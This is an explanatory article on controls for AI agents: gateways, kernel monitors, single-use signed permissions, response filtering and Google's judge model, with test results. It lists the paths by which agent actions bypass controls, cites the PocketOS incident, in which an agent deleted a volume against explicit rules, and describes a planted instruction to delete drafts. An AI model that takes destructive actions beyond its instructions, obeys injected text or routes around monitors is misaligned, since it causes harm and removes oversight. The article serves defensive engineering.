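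Researchers listed 15 paths by which an agent's harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, can carry out a decision. They described eight arrangements of controls, from none to a monitor in the operating system's kernel, and worked out which paths each covers. Their software runs a fixed set of 15 actions and compares the control's records with a separate record from the kernel. It classifies each action as checked by the control, as prevented by something else such as a network filter, or as one that bypassed the control.

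The tests covered four of the 15 paths. The expected results for the three gateway arrangements, which the runs confirmed for the kinds of action they included, were:

| Path | Gateway only | Gateway, with direct connections blocked | The same, with local tools also sent through the gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call to a tool server over the web protocol HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked |
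| Call to a tool server on the same machine | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Direct network connection, for example from a cloud command | Bypassed | Prevented | Prevented |
| File operation inside the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed |

The PocketOS deletion belongs in the third row, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway. A gateway alone would have missed the request, but a network filter that allowed connections only through the gateway would have prevented the deletion.

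Controls inside the harness cover more than a gateway does, but five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement except monitoring in the kernel. These paths include background processes that continue after a tool call finishes and jobs that an agent hands to a scheduler. A kernel monitor can in principle observe everything except work that stays in the harness's memory, but its records don't include the contents of requests. They may show that the agent connected to AWS, but not whether it listed or deleted a database.

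Toyoda and colleagues did not test cloud guardrails. An ordinary SCP applies to a request to AWS whichever path the request takes, but it does not protect files on the developer's laptop, which only the local controls can cover.

The researchers' results for the 11 untested paths come from analysis. Several of these results also depend on how a company connects its systems, such as whether an agent started by another agent inherits the same controls.

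### Approving one exact action

A cloud guardrail can let a role delete databases, but it can't check whether a person approved a particular deletion. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a gateway that can. The agent submits the exact action proposed, and a separate system checks the request and issues a signed permission for that action, target and set of parameters. Only the gateway holds the credential for the target. It compares the request with the permission, records the permission as used and then sends the request.

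A single-use permission that names its target addresses three problems with ordinary approvals. An agent approved to shut down a test machine can't shut down a production one instead. Two copies of an agent can't use the same permission at the same time. And if the cloud's response is lost, the agent can't repeat the action, because the permission counts as used even when nobody knows whether the change took effect.

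He and Yu tested the second property by making 6,560 simultaneous attempts to claim 82 permissions, an average of 80 for each. Exactly one attempt succeeded for each permission. In another test, 32 concurrent calls produced a single change, and a retry after a lost response did not send the target another request.

These are good results for the bookkeeping, but the test system was small. It ran on one computer with a simulated target and a script in place of a misled agent. When the researchers gave the system a deliberately permissive policy, it authorized a harmful action. The design ensures that the action carried out is the one approved, but whether the approval is sound still depends on the policy and the people behind it. The design also assumes that the agent has no other credential for the target, which was not true at PocketOS.

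### Filtering what an agent can see

Most cloud guardrails allow or deny a whole request, but a gateway can also change the request or remove part of the response. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gateway for an agent that has to summarize the issues in one engineering project, using a credential that can read many. The gateway narrows the query to the right project and removes secret fields before the model receives the answer. The data owner sets the maximum access, and a policy for the individual agent can only reduce it, much as a permission boundary does.

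The researchers work for the data company Redpanda and based their prototype on the company's production system. They tested it with four models on simulated versions of the workplace tools Jira and ServiceNow. All the agents had written instructions about what they must not do, and one group also had the gateway. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through.

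| Measure, across 3,621 trials | Instructions only | With the gateway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials with a failure, in the main comparison | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requests fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The reduction in failures shrinks to 41.2 percentage points when each cluster of related trials counts equally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 27.7 to 54.9 points, so the benefit is large but its size is uncertain.

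The drop in fulfilled requests is a real drawback, although the first column includes work that agents completed by exposing data. On a stricter measure that counts only useful work with no failure or disclosure, the gateway raised completion by 21.8 points. It didn't prevent every leak, and in four answers the model worked out an exact protected value that it had never received.

For an agent that operates a cloud, the study is more informative about reading than about deletion. It left out controls on changes to production systems and long-lasting human approvals. Written instructions alone were a poor control in these tests, which fits Crane's report that both Cursor's rules and the company's own prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions.

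In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha recommends combining gateways with admission policies and several other controls on Kubernetes. The paper has a table matching controls to threats and works through four hypothetical attacks, but it reports no measured attack success rates or overhead. It therefore remains unknown how much the full combination adds to any single control.

### Google's judge model

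Google is previewing a gateway policy in which a second language model judges an agent's tool calls. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, this model checks a proposed call against the user's request and against rules that a company has written in ordinary language. If the call fails either check, it doesn't run and the agent receives a denial message.

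In Google's example, a finance team's agent can search files, send email and delete drafts. It reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. The agent has permission to delete drafts, so a permissions check alone would allow this. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it and no policy allows it.

Google Cloud describes this as a check on tool calls that the model proposes, before the agent carries them out. A judge could therefore check a shell command that a gateway in front of the tool servers would miss. In the PocketOS case, blocking the deletion would have been well justified, since nobody had asked the agent to delete a volume. But the judge could have blocked it only if it received the model's responses, and Google's judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece.

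Google acknowledges that the judge's verdicts may also vary, and recommends reviewing them in a dry run before enforcing them and using the judge alongside other controls. The judge gets its facts from the conversation and the agent's instructions, so a rule about production databases works only if the judge can identify which databases are in production. By contrast, an SCP takes the account from the request itself.

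| | Cloud guardrail | Gateway with fixed rules | Google's judge model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it can see | The principal, action, resource and condition keys | The arguments of a tool call and, in some designs, the response | The proposed call, the conversation and the agent's instructions |
| What it misses | The purpose of a request, and commands sent straight to a database | Actions that don't pass through the gateway | Streamed responses, and agents not connected to it |
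| Does the same input always get the same verdict? | Yes, while the policies stay the same | Yes, if the rules and the outside facts they use stay the same | No |

Because of these differences, each control suits a different kind of destructive request. An SCP is the best place for a rule with few exceptions, such as a ban on deleting production databases, because it applies however the agent connects. A fixed gateway rule can reject a DROP TABLE command that the agent sends through a database tool, which an SCP can't block. The judge suits deletions that are sometimes legitimate, such as clearing old drafts, because whether to allow them depends on what the user asked for.

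A company can combine the judge with ordinary allow and deny policies, which Google Cloud says the same Agent Gateway can also enforce. A deny policy can block the calls that an agent should never make, so the judge evaluates only the rest. If the judge wrongly approves a call, a guardrail on the underlying cloud request can still stop it.
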